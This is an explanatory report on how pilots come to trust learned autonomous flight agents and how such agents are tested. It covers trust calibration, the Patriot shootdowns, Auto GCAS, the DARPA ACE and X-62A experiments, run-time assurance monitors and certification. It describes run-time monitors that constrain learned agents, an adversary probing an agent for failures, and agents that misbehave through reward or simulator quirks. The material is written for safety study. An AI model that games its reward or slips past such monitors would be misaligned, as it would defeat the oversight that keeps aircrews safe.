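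Reliance means leaving a task to the machine, whatever one thinks of it. A pilot busy with two opponents may leave a third to a drone they consider poor, because nobody else can deal with that opponent. Another pilot may think highly of the drone but fly by hand because the squadron's rules require it.

Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that would justify trusting a machine with a given task. Heron's agent was trustworthy in simulated gunfights with perfect data on both aircraft, but that is poor evidence of how trustworthy it would be in gunfights with a noisy radar.

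Calibration is the match between how far people trust or rely on a machine and how well it performs. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, presented a simple test for it, which comes from the researchers Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada. Let A be the chance that the agent succeeds at a task, M the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand, and T the pilot's estimate of A. Then

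overtrust: T > M > A

undertrust: T < M < A

| Pilot's own chance (M) | Agent's chance (A) | Pilot's estimate of the agent (T) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40% | 80% | Overtrust: the pilot hands over a fight they would have handled better |
| 60% | 80% | 40% | Undertrust: the pilot keeps a fight the agent would have handled better |
| 60% | 80% | 95% | Neither: the estimate is wrong but handing over is right |

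The test compares the agent with the pilot, so a pilot can badly overrate an agent and still pass. This is sensible for a single decision but less so over many fights, because a pilot who thinks the agent wins 95% of the time, when it actually wins 80%, may stop watching for the fights it loses.

Researchers call relying too much "misuse" and relying too little "disuse". Neither word implies that the person was careless.

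### What people base their trust on

In 1995 Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed that people judge one another's trustworthiness on ability, benevolence and integrity. For example, a flight lead wants to know whether a wingman can hold formation, cares about getting the lead home, and will stick to the briefed plan when nobody is checking. Lee and See adapted the scheme to automation by replacing the three qualities with performance (how well the machine does the job), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it to do).

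Performance applies to a learned agent with little change. Engineers can count its wins, losses and broken limits, but the results apply only to conditions like those of the test.

Process is harder to assess, because nobody can read a learned policy the way an engineer reads a set of rules. People can instead inspect the reward function, the simulator, and any run-time assurance around the finished policy. A pilot who learns that the simulator had no penalty for collisions knows something useful about the agent, even if nobody can explain a particular turn.

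Purpose can mean what the designers wanted or what the reward function scored, and the two may differ. PHANG-MAN, for instance, probably learned to break off too early because of a change that its designers made only to give it more practice. A pilot who trusts an agent because its makers had good intentions is therefore also assuming that they expressed those intentions correctly in the reward function.

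Benevolence and integrity fit machines worst. An agent rewarded for a teammate's survival may protect teammates in situations like those it trained on. A human wingman who cares about the lead will also improvise to help the lead when something unplanned happens, and there is much less reason to expect that of a trained policy. The closest equivalent to integrity is run-time assurance, which imposes a few limits on the agent from outside. Hobbs and Li object to attributing human qualities such as ethical behaviour to software. They would rather ask whether people are using it in a safe, trusted and ethical way, and they note that its use can have any one of these qualities without the others.

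### The argument that machines can only be relied on

Some philosophers distinguish trust from reliance more sharply. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that a person can betray someone who trusts them but can only disappoint someone who relies on them without trust. Kant's neighbours supposedly told the time by his daily walk. If he had slept in, they would have been late, but he would not have betrayed them. If trust requires someone capable of betrayal, and software has no commitments to break, then a pilot can rely on a drone but cannot trust it.

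Heather Roff and David Danks applied a version of this distinction to autonomous weapons in 2018. They accepted that one kind of trust requires only predictability, and that people can have it in all sorts of tools. But they argued that a truly autonomous weapon would not be predictable enough in a changing battle. Soldiers would need the deeper trust they have in comrades, which depends on understanding another's values, beliefs and dispositions. The way armed forces buy weapons and train people to use them does not let soldiers develop that trust. Roff and Danks therefore concluded that it is unavailable at present, but not that it is impossible.

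*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies, describes a binary choice between seeing autonomous weapons as tools and seeing them as moral agents. For people who take the first view, reliability and predictability are enough for trust, while people who take the second require more.

One reply is that the dispute is mostly about the word "trust." Lee and See's definition mentions uncertainty and vulnerability but not motives, and a pilot beside an armed drone faces plenty of both. That is fair, but it doesn't address Roff and Danks's practical worry about what could justify the attitude, whatever it is called.

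Pilots rarely need to predict each manoeuvre an autonomous agent makes, but they do need to know how often it fails, in what conditions, and which limits it will not cross. Testing can supply some of this information. A frozen policy also has at least one advantage over a new wingman, because fatigue and anger do not affect it.

People can also trust those behind the machine. When the Air Force Research Laboratory asked F-16 pilots about a new safety system, it found that the strong reputation of the test pilots who had worked on the system helped pilots trust it. But a front-line pilot may know nothing about the people who wrote an agent's reward function, and even people acting in good faith could make a mistake in it.

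These replies work well for narrow tasks such as dodging a missile. They work less well when the situation is unlike anything in the tests, because a human comrade would then rely on values to decide what to do. Roff and Danks therefore have a stronger case against giving an agent wide discretion than against giving it a single job.

### Relying too much: the Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, the system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the shootdown killed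 its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The British inquiry found that the crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and much less on spotting false alarms. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

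That protocol makes sense under heavy missile attack, when a crew that reacts slowly may be killed. But in the 2003 war, by the task force's count, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the missiles it reported would have been friendly aircraft. Software that classifies almost every aircraft correctly can therefore still deserve much less trust when it raises an alarm.

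The shootings are the standard example of misuse, but over-reliance was only one cause. The inquiry also criticised the classification criteria as too broad and found that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. It is hard to know whether the operators had great faith in the software or had doubts and no time to act on them. Either would have produced the same reliance. Responsibility for such reliance is a separate question and depends partly on who trained the crews and wrote the protocol.

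### Relying too little: automatic ground collision avoidance

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and hands control back. It is meant for pilots who have lost consciousness under g or lost track of which way is up. Pilots can turn it off. According to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a briefing for air-safety investigators, work on the system began in 1983 or earlier and met "fierce resistance" from pilots. It reached the F-16 fleet in the autumn of 2014.

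In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) asked 15 experimental test pilots what had shaped their trust in the system. Avoidance of false alarms came first, as the pilots mostly feared that the system would take the controls when nothing was wrong. The designers had anticipated this and ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not impede the pilot" second, and "avoid collisions" third.

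To find out what pilots would regard as interference, the designers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The designers defined the "nuisance budget" as the time between the point at which a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last moment at which a maximum pull-up would clear the ground. The system can act within this window without annoying the pilot. Earlier designs had used height above the ground, which doesn't account for how fast the ground is approaching.

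The Air Force Research Laboratory then followed front-line pilots' opinions from 2015 to 2018. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarised the F-16 results:

| Year of study | Surveyed | Interviewed | Level of trust | Pilots who had experienced an activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
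| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high, across the board | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), early faults had caused uncertainty, and some units flew with it off. Technical explanations of the faults helped. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, found that pilots blamed faults on hardware problems, and that activations did not damage the system's reputation.

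Evidence that the system saved lives changed most minds. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions an early save of an F-16 over Syria. Lyons describes the tipping point as the rescue of a student pilot, which the aircraft recorded on video and which became "kind of legendary". Pilots also used a button that triggers a similar recovery on demand, so they knew what the manoeuvre felt like before they needed it. Hobbs and Li write that the system had saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s by 2023.

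The surveys are limited because the number of respondents fell by nearly half and Lyons reports levels of trust as labels, not scores. The pilots' knowledge also improved while engineers were using the findings to improve the system, so the effects of the two on trust cannot be separated. Some units turned the system off for formation flying, where a sudden pull-up next to another aircraft is dangerous, so not every early doubt was a case of disuse.

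High trust can lead pilots to take more risks. The F-16's head-up display shows two chevrons that move toward each other as the system gets closer to acting, and pilots liked them because they made the system predictable. In 2015, Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would. By the third year of the surveys, pilots were using the chevrons in strafing practice and operations. This may be harmless, but it is close to what Lyons and colleagues warned about.

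Auto GCAS is a favourable case for trust because it does one thing, it uses a manoeuvre every pilot already knows, and its successes are easy to see because pilots survive. The Have Remy agent that turned by pushing the aircraft into negative g had none of these advantages, even if the turn was a good one. A drone wingman will also make many decisions that nobody can judge at the time.

Pilots who direct several drones will also have to decide how much to distrust the others when one fails. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports an experiment in which fighter pilots' distrust of a faulty drone did not spread to the reliable ones, though the researchers want to see the result replicated. Such trust is well calibrated if the fault is a broken sensor, but if the fault is in a learned policy that all the drones run, the pilots should lose confidence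 in every one of them.

### Ways to measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. They infer it from things they can record, each of which is also affected by factors other than trust.

| Measure | What researchers record | What else can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questionnaire | Ratings of the machine before, during or after a flight | Memory, politeness, different readings of the scale |
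| Takeovers | When and how often the pilot disconnects the agent | Impatience, orders, enjoyment of flying |
| Gaze | How the pilot's eyes divide their time between the fight and other work | A demanding second task, curiosity |
| Physiology | Heart rate, sweating and similar signs | g forces, effort, fear of the enemy |
| Second task | Speed and accuracy at other work while the agent flies | Skill at that work, general overload |

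Questionnaires are easy to give to hundreds of pilots, as with Auto GCAS, but it is doubtful whether the answers predict behaviour. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators complete four trials of a computer test with several simultaneous flying-related tasks. Automation was available for every task and was right either 70% or 90% of the time. The aviators filled in one standard questionnaire on their general readiness to trust technology and another on their trust in this system.

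Aviators who were generally more trusting reported more trust in the system, but neither score predicted how much they used it. Use depended more on the type of task and the workload. Aviators were more likely to hand over tasks that changed constantly, such as tracking a target, and more likely to accept a prompt to use the automation when they were busy. Tasks went better the longer the automation was on, but the aviators did not feel that their workload was lower. No lives were at stake in the study, and with only 17 participants, a weak link between trust and use could have gone undetected.

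Hartzler, however, had people rate their trust during a search-and-rescue exercise instead of afterwards, and found trusting behaviour more common at moments when they reported high trust. Part of the gap that Ranes and colleagues found may therefore come from asking people only after the task. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the separate concern that surveys written for human teams or ordinary automation may miss what is particular to a mixed team.

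Ranes and colleagues left physiology out of their study because the available signals show arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. The problem is worse in a fighter, where a pilot's heart will race in a 5 g turn regardless of how much the pilot trusts whatever is flying the aircraft. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) looked at how workload varies with the phase of a dogfight and the positions of the two aircraft. Researchers would need to subtract such effects before they could infer trust from what remains of the signal.

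### The ACE trust experiments

DARPA made trust a separate strand of its ACE programme from the start. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* quotes the programme's announcement, which promised methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust". Calibrating trust conflicts with increasing it whenever pilots already trust an agent too much.

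In the basic design, the agent fights a dogfight in the pilot's own aircraft while the pilot manages a wider battle on a screen. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) describes dividing the pilot's attention in this way and tracking the pilot's eyes from the helmet. A pilot who doesn't trust the agent is expected to keep looking up from the screen instead of concentrating on the wider battle. Javorsek, a former manager of ACE, also wanted the Air Force to count flying hours per disengagement, as developers of self-driving cars count miles per disengagement.

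Much of the flying took place at the University of Iowa, in L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded the pilot's physical responses. *Automating Flight Control* explains that the agent generated commands and a safety pilot in the other seat carried them out. This precaution was sensible, but it weakens the measurement. The test subject presumably knew that the safety pilot could refuse a suicidal command, so some of the trust may have been in the safety pilot.

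In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario*, Lyons, Highland and colleagues (2022) used a similar arrangement, in which a human pilot flew by following an agent's directions. Six students from the Air Force's Test Pilot School rated how appropriate the agent's behaviour was against an easy, a medium and a hard opponent. The ratings varied with the opponent's difficulty, so a pilot's opinion of an agent after one kind of fight does not reliably predict their opinion after another.

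*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes the fullest experiment made public, in which nine pilots worked on a mission-management task while monitoring an agent in a dogfight. During nine live-flight scenarios, the researchers recorded how often pilots disconnected the agent, how much they cross-checked it and how hard they were working, and compared these measures with conventional trust ratings. They concluded that all three could indicate trust in real time. A squadron would need to know whether that trust was appropriate, excessive or too low, a question the researchers left for later.

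SoarTech, which develops military software, led the first phase of another part of the work, with partners including Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the Iowa laboratory. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) reports that the company modelled pilots' trust from their interactions and physiological data, and tested a display of how trustworthy the agent was. Taylor, who worked at SoarTech, described a virtual-reality cockpit in which the pilot could take over at any time. The headset showed the agent's own assessment of whether it was attacking, neutral or defending. It also showed a separate program's estimate of the agent's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and warned of upcoming hard turns.

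Pilots found the first of these useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The estimate of the chance of winning was hard to compute and would be useless unless it was reliable. The turn warning did not fully work. The agents reassessed the situation several times a second, faster than a person can read, so the display had to smooth their output. Taylor noted that a system meant to calibrate trust must sometimes prompt the pilot to trust the agent less. Neither account includes numerical results.

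*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), a study partly funded by ACE, tested a system for guiding pilots' attention. When the system was on, pilots performed better on their other tasks, reported a lower workload and trusted the agent more. The agents only appeared to control the aircraft. Better task performance is welcome in any case, but more trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agent too little before.

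DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions a "Trust Capstone" that the Test Pilot School held in simulators in January 2023, and trust-calibration flights in the X-62A planned for later that year. No results from either appear to be public, nor does any count of how often ACE pilots interrupted an agent that was doing well or failed to interrupt one that was not.

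### Trust over the course of a flight

The ACE measurements cover a few minutes of combat, while a Canadian study covered whole flights in a light aeroplane. Ribbit, a Toronto company, fitted its autonomy software to a two-seat Challenger 2 that can fly with or without a pilot on board, and collected about 200 hours of data on taxiing, take-off, cruise and landing between 2021 and 2023. For *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) then asked two test pilots and three engineers to review the cockpit videos and flight data and rate their trust from 0 to 1.

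They also asked for a threshold, the level of trust the person needed to let the software continue. The person takes over when the threshold exceeds their trust, which can happen because trust has fallen or because the situation requires more of it.

During taxiing, the threshold was low and trust was steady. The threshold rose during the take-off run, and the pilot's hand hovered over the disconnect switch. Just after lift-off, any sudden dip of the nose raised pilots' stress and slightly lowered their trust in the software, even when the dip was safe. During the cruise, trust rose slowly as the software held its course more precisely and smoothly than the pilot could. The threshold was highest on landing.

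Two of the observations suggest problems with measuring trust by counting takeovers. Pilots sometimes took over during taxiing out of impatience rather than worry, because the software accelerated and braked too gently for their taste. And in tests that required shaking the aircraft to measure its response, pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying themselves. That looks like undertrust, although the pilots knew that the software had finer control.

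The ratings are rough evidence. Five people reconstructed their feelings afterward, partly from clues such as their own hand positions and the timing of disconnections, so they were almost bound to report a high threshold when the video showed a hand over the switch. Most of the researchers also worked for Ribbit. The distinction between trust and threshold is still useful because it explains how a pilot could leave an agent alone in one phase of a fight and disconnect it in the next without changing their opinion of it.

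### What a trust score hides

Suppose a pilot supervises an agent through 100 engagements. The agent errs in 10 of them. The pilot takes over in 30, and 6 of those takeovers catch an error.

| | Agent errs | Agent does not err | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot takes over | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Pilot leaves it alone | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The pilot relied on the agent too much in 4 engagements and too little in 24, so neither "trusts too much" nor "trusts too little" accurately describes this pilot.

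Afterwards the pilot rates the agent 5 out of 7 for trust. A second pilot, who takes over in 30 engagements at random, would on average catch 3 errors, miss 7 and make 27 needless takeovers. A third, very perceptive pilot might also take over 30 times but catch all 10 errors, with 20 needless takeovers. All three leave the agent alone equally often and could honestly give it a 5. The aircraft's survival depends on when the pilots rely on the agent, but the score reflects at best how often they do.

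An accurate opinion of the agent would not solve this. If the pilot would do slightly worse by hand and correctly believes that the agent gets 90% of engagements right, Okamura and Yamada's test shows neither overtrust nor undertrust. The pilot knows how often the agent fails but is poor at telling when, and so still misses 4 errors and takes over needlessly 24 times.

Nor does it necessarily help to raise the score. Suppose reassuring experience makes the pilot more relaxed but no better at spotting trouble. The pilot might now take over 16 times, catching 4 errors and interrupting needlessly 12 times. Needless takeovers have halved, and missed errors have gone from 4 to 6. Whether this is progress depends on how bad a missed error is. Let a needless takeover cost 1 and a missed error cost C, and ignore the pilot's own mistakes. The total costs are

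original pilot: 4C + 24

relaxed pilot: 6C + 12

never taking over: 10C

always taking over: 90

| Cost of a missed error, in needless takeovers (C) | Cheapest behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Below 3 | Never take over |
| 3 to 6 | Take over 16 times, like the relaxed pilot |
| 6 to 16.5 | Take over 30 times, like the original pilot |
| Above 16.5 | Fly every engagement by hand |

For a cheap drone on a low-stakes task, the relaxed pilot may be the better supervisor. When the agent is flying the pilot's own aircraft, a missed error could easily do more harm than 16 needless takeovers, and in that case the pilot should not hand over the fight at all. Only a better sense of when the agent is failing would reduce both missed errors and needless takeovers, and SoarTech's displays were meant to provide it.

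Such a table is hard to fill in because researchers can see what the agent did in the 70 engagements that the pilot left alone, but not what it would have done in the other 30. They therefore cannot tell which takeovers were necessary. They can replay those 30 engagements in a simulator without the pilot's intervention, but the results are only as reliable as the evidence that the agent behaves the same way in the air.

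## Testing whether a learned agent deserves trust

Pilots' trust scores measure how they regard an agent, so they are a poor guide to whether it should be trusted with a task. Better evidence comes from the agent's record in simulation and in real aircraft, and from the limits that other software can enforce on it. So far, this evidence supports only the conclusion that learned agents can fly a fighter through a dogfight without breaking safety rules, provided the aircraft has automatic limits and a pilot on board. There is very little public evidence on how often they win, and even less on how they would cope with an enemy who had studied them.

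### The X-62A flights

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force's Test Pilot School can program to handle like other aircraft. Learned agents made their first flights in it from 1 to 16 December 2022, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flight tests, shared between its own long-range programme and DARPA's ACE. AFRL's agents fought a simulated adversary beyond visual range, while the ACE agents, from four developers, fought simulated dogfights. According to Robotics 24/7's *Lockheed Martin VISTA Plane Used AI to Fly*, an agent had control for more than 17 hours in all. Engineers could swap agents in minutes, or update one with data from a flight and fly it again within hours. DARPA reported no major issues but found "some differences" from the simulated results, which it did not describe.

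In September 2023, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. The testers started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, two aircraft flying straight at each other would have been 1.1 seconds from a collision.

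Kohler also confirms the programme's totals of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) places the flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Neither account states whether the 21 flights include all 12 December tests, some of which used AFRL's agents.

Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could disengage the agent at any time. The Air Force said they never had to during the dogfights, but its statement does not cover the other flights. A DARPA video goes further, stating that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

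Officials withheld the agents' win record on national security grounds. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, argued that asking who won missed much of what the team had tested. His argument is reasonable for a safety test, but without the record, outsiders can't judge the agents' skill. In December 2023, soon after a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed combat, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". It is unclear whether he meant live or simulated fights.

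The agents also flew under a system, first proven in the late 1990s, that automatically monitors over 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, found this "disconcerting", because things still look bad for a moment before they improve. But the trips let the school rate every test as "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying, even though Gray called the agents "completely unproven".

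The clean record is therefore the combined result of the agent, the trips and the pilot. Judging the agent alone would require knowing how often it set off a trip, which the official accounts do not report.

### How run-time assurance works

Safety trips are a form of run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the usual parts as a monitor, which watches the aircraft and the commands it receives, and a backup controller, which has a simple safe manoeuvre ready. A switching rule connects them. In a typical design, the following happens many times a second:

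1. The agent proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts whether the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits after that command.
3. If it could, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it could not, the backup takes over.

The rule has to act well before the aircraft reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman who must stay at least 30 metres from the lead. If the wingman is closing at speed v and can slow down at a rate a relative to the lead, the backup must take over while the gap is still at least

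30 + v² / (2a)

At a closing speed of 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, this comes to 70 metres. A wingman closing at that speed from 60 metres away has not yet broken the rule but can no longer avoid breaking it by braking.

Auto GCAS makes the same kind of prediction about the ground. In May 2016, it rescued an unconscious student pilot whose F-16 had fallen more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

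The monitor's checks do not depend on how the agent chooses its commands. Engineers can therefore verify the monitor and the backup once and then change the agent as often as they like, which helps explain how the X-62A team could fly updated agents within hours. The backup can also be much less capable than the agent. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup only has to keep the system safe, not do the agent's job.

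A sudden switch to the backup can ruin a manoeuvre that was going well. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a more gradual method on the X-62A. Their software blends the pilot's command with the backup's, using a weight λ that rises from 0 (full pilot control) towards 1 (full backup control) as the aircraft nears a limit. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on g, altitude and position, and the software kept the aircraft within all of them. The tests used a human pilot. In principle the method works the same whatever the source of the commands, but a learned agent might spend much longer near a limit than a test pilot would.

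### What run-time assurance can guarantee

Run-time assurance works well for limits that engineers can define using quantities the aircraft measures, if the aircraft also has a reliable way to avoid crossing them. Examples include minimum altitude, separation from other aircraft, structural load and the boundaries of a training area.

Even these guarantees hold only if the engineers' model of the aircraft is accurate. If the wingman can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, stopping takes 50 metres instead of 40. A backup that takes over at 70 metres will then leave a gap of 20 metres and break the limit, even though every part worked as designed. Engineers can allow for this with wider margins, but then the backup will interrupt more manoeuvres that were safe.

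Nobody can write a comparable limit for good tactics. An agent can stay above the minimum altitude and clear of its teammates and still lose every fight. The backup may even make a loss more likely, because it avoids the ground by rolling level and pulling up, a maneuver that an enemy with a missile can predict.

Run-time monitors can prevent only some mistaken shots. A monitor can block a shot if a friendly aircraft is in the line of fire, and the ACE team tested whether its agents complied with rules on weapon zones and clear avenues of fire. But if the sensors have labelled a friendly aircraft as hostile, a monitor that uses the same label will let the shot through. Run-time assurance could have prevented the Patriot shootings only with an independent way to identify the aircraft.

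A CCA also lacks the X-62A's last protection, a pilot on board who can take control after a trip. So its backup must be able to keep flying the aircraft until the agent can safely resume or someone on the ground or in another aircraft steps in.

### Why simulated results may not carry over

An agent's record in simulation is good evidence only to the extent that the agent meets the same conditions in the air. Even very small differences can matter. Discrepancies of one part in a million between graphics chips changed who won some of PHANG-MAN's fights.

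A full 300-second fight at 50 actions a second has 15,000 steps, so if these errors grew by just 0.1% at each step, they would be about three million times larger by the end. To fix this, Pope and colleagues cut observations to six decimal places and actions to two. This hides most of the differences, but two numbers a millionth apart will still differ after being cut to two decimal places about once in 10,000 times. With four controls and 50 actions a second, that could happen about once every 50 seconds.

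Such differences may not change an agent's average win rate, because they turn some losses into wins and some wins into losses. But they make a single simulated fight weak evidence of what the same agent would do on the aircraft's own computer.

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports other problems from a smaller project, in which a learned policy flew an interceptor against a moving fixed-wing target. When early attempts failed, the researchers could not tell whether the policy or the target tracking was to blame, so they gave the policy a virtual target, which it intercepted. In earlier flight tests, data had reached the aircraft 10 to 20 times a second, compared with 40 to 50 in training. Training had also never covered what happens after an interception, because the simulation always stopped at that point. In real flight, the interceptor carried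 on through the virtual target and then manoeuvred aggressively to find it again.

Test teams try to catch problems with a learned agent before it flies. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, describes how the ACE teams ran their agents first entirely in simulation, then on real hardware connected to a simulated world, and finally in flight. The hardware stage can reveal problems with chips and timing, but not hazards that are missing from the simulated world.

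The X-62A flights showed that learned flying skills can transfer to a real fighter, but they were a much weaker test of whether an agent can make sense of a real battle. James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School during ACE and later manager of ACE's successor at DARPA, told Aerospace America that the agents had "perfect" information and worked with simulations instead of live sensors.

### What 21 clean flights can show

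The X-62A's safety record is encouraging but short. If the chance of a violation on any one flight is p, the chance of 21 flights without one is (1 − p)²¹. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 13%

If DARPA's statement about safe-flight norms covers all 21 flights, the violation rate could still be as high as about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence.

| Flights without a violation | Highest violation rate they leave open, at 95% confidence |
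| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 13% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. The simulations and the safety trips give some reason to think it is. Even 250 sorties, the number a new F-16 pilot flies before flight-lead training, would only lower the limit to 1.2%, but commanders also count on a human pilot's good judgement carrying over.

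The calculation also assumes that all 21 flights tested the same software, but several developers supplied agents, and the team changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of flight-critical software per flight. If the final version of an agent flew only three times, those three flights are consistent with a violation rate of up to 63%. Counting the several engagements in each flight separately would overstate the evidence, because engagements flown on the same day with the same software are not independent.

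Flight tests alone cannot establish the safety levels that civil aviation expects. Hobbs and colleagues cite a standard of one failure of the worst kind per billion flight hours. Showing that an aircraft meets this standard at 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 500 CCAs, each flying 300 hours a year, would need 20,000 years to fly that many hours. Testing to a standard of one failure per 100,000 hours would take the same fleet two years, which is feasible but means putting the whole fleet into service before the evidence is complete.

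### An enemy who looks for weaknesses

These statistics apply only to future flights that resemble the tests, and an enemy will try to make real fights different. If an agent mishandles 1% of the situations it meets, testers who sample situations at random need 299 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. An enemy experimenting at random needs the same number, but once it finds a failure, it can try to recreate that failure in every later fight. The agent's 99% success rate in testing would then be a poor predictor of its success in combat.

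The enemy may not be able to force the situation every time, and the agent's owners can retrain it once they notice. However, retraining produces a new policy, and much of the old one's test record no longer applies. A force that updates its agents every week to stay ahead of the enemy will always fly agents with short test records.

PHANG-MAN shows how badly results against familiar opponents can mislead. Before the AlphaDogfight final, its designers tested the version they would enter against three opponents, chosen because they resembled earlier versions of rival agents. It won 64, 62 and 65 of its 100 fights against each, but in the final it won only 4 of 20 against Heron's agent. The tests used a mixture of starting positions and the final used only neutral ones, which may explain part of the drop. But Heron's agent was also better than any of the test opponents, and no one has reported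 that it was trained specifically to beat PHANG-MAN.

Testers can reduce this problem by acting as the enemy. They can freeze the agent, train an opponent rewarded only for beating it, and see what the opponent discovers. Testers learn a lot from finding a failure this way, but less from finding none, because an enemy may have more time, more computers or a better idea.

### The missing route to certification

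To certify a system, an authority determines that it meets the standards for its class. Valpiani told reporters in April 2024 that no pathway existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning. One difficulty is that a learned policy has no readable rules for an inspector to check against its requirements.

The problem predates fighter agents trained by reinforcement learning. Between 2006 and 2008, NASA flew a neural network that adapted during flight, and compared the aircraft's handling with and without it when control surfaces failed. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), the work raised concerns about unpredictable behaviour in unexpected conditions. In 2009 NASA began another project to make adaptive controls easier to understand and verify. Freezing a policy before flight removes one source of unpredictability,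 because the policy that flies is the same one engineers tested.

Hobbs and Li argued in 2023 that run-time assurance was the most likely way to certify learned agents in the near term, until engineers could prove more about the neural networks themselves. ASTM F3269-21, a standard for uncrewed aircraft, already described how to keep software too complex to verify within safe bounds. The main roadmaps for certifying neural networks focused on tasks such as machine perception, so reinforcement learning still lacked its own certification criteria.

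This route would certify that the aircraft stays within its limits, whatever the agent does. That may be enough to let a drone share airspace with other aircraft. An air force would still need another way to decide whether the agent fights well enough to be worth sending.

The Pentagon has also produced a guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, which *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) lists among its references. Such guidance helps testers plan their work but does not certify a system. Test organisations have otherwise concentrated on improving their test aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* describes upgrades that will let researchers test agents on the X-62A with several kinds of real sensor.

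### Readiness scales

Engineers often rate a technology's maturity from 1 to 9. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, proposed two such scales for spacecraft, one for how ready the autonomy is and one for how far people trust it. Some of the steps are:

| Level | Readiness | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | The core functions work in a simple simulation | A tester finds the performance acceptable and understandable |
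| 5 | The software works in real time with highly realistic inputs | An operator does, in a simulator |
| 7 | A prototype works in its final environment or a close match | An operator does, in operational conditions |
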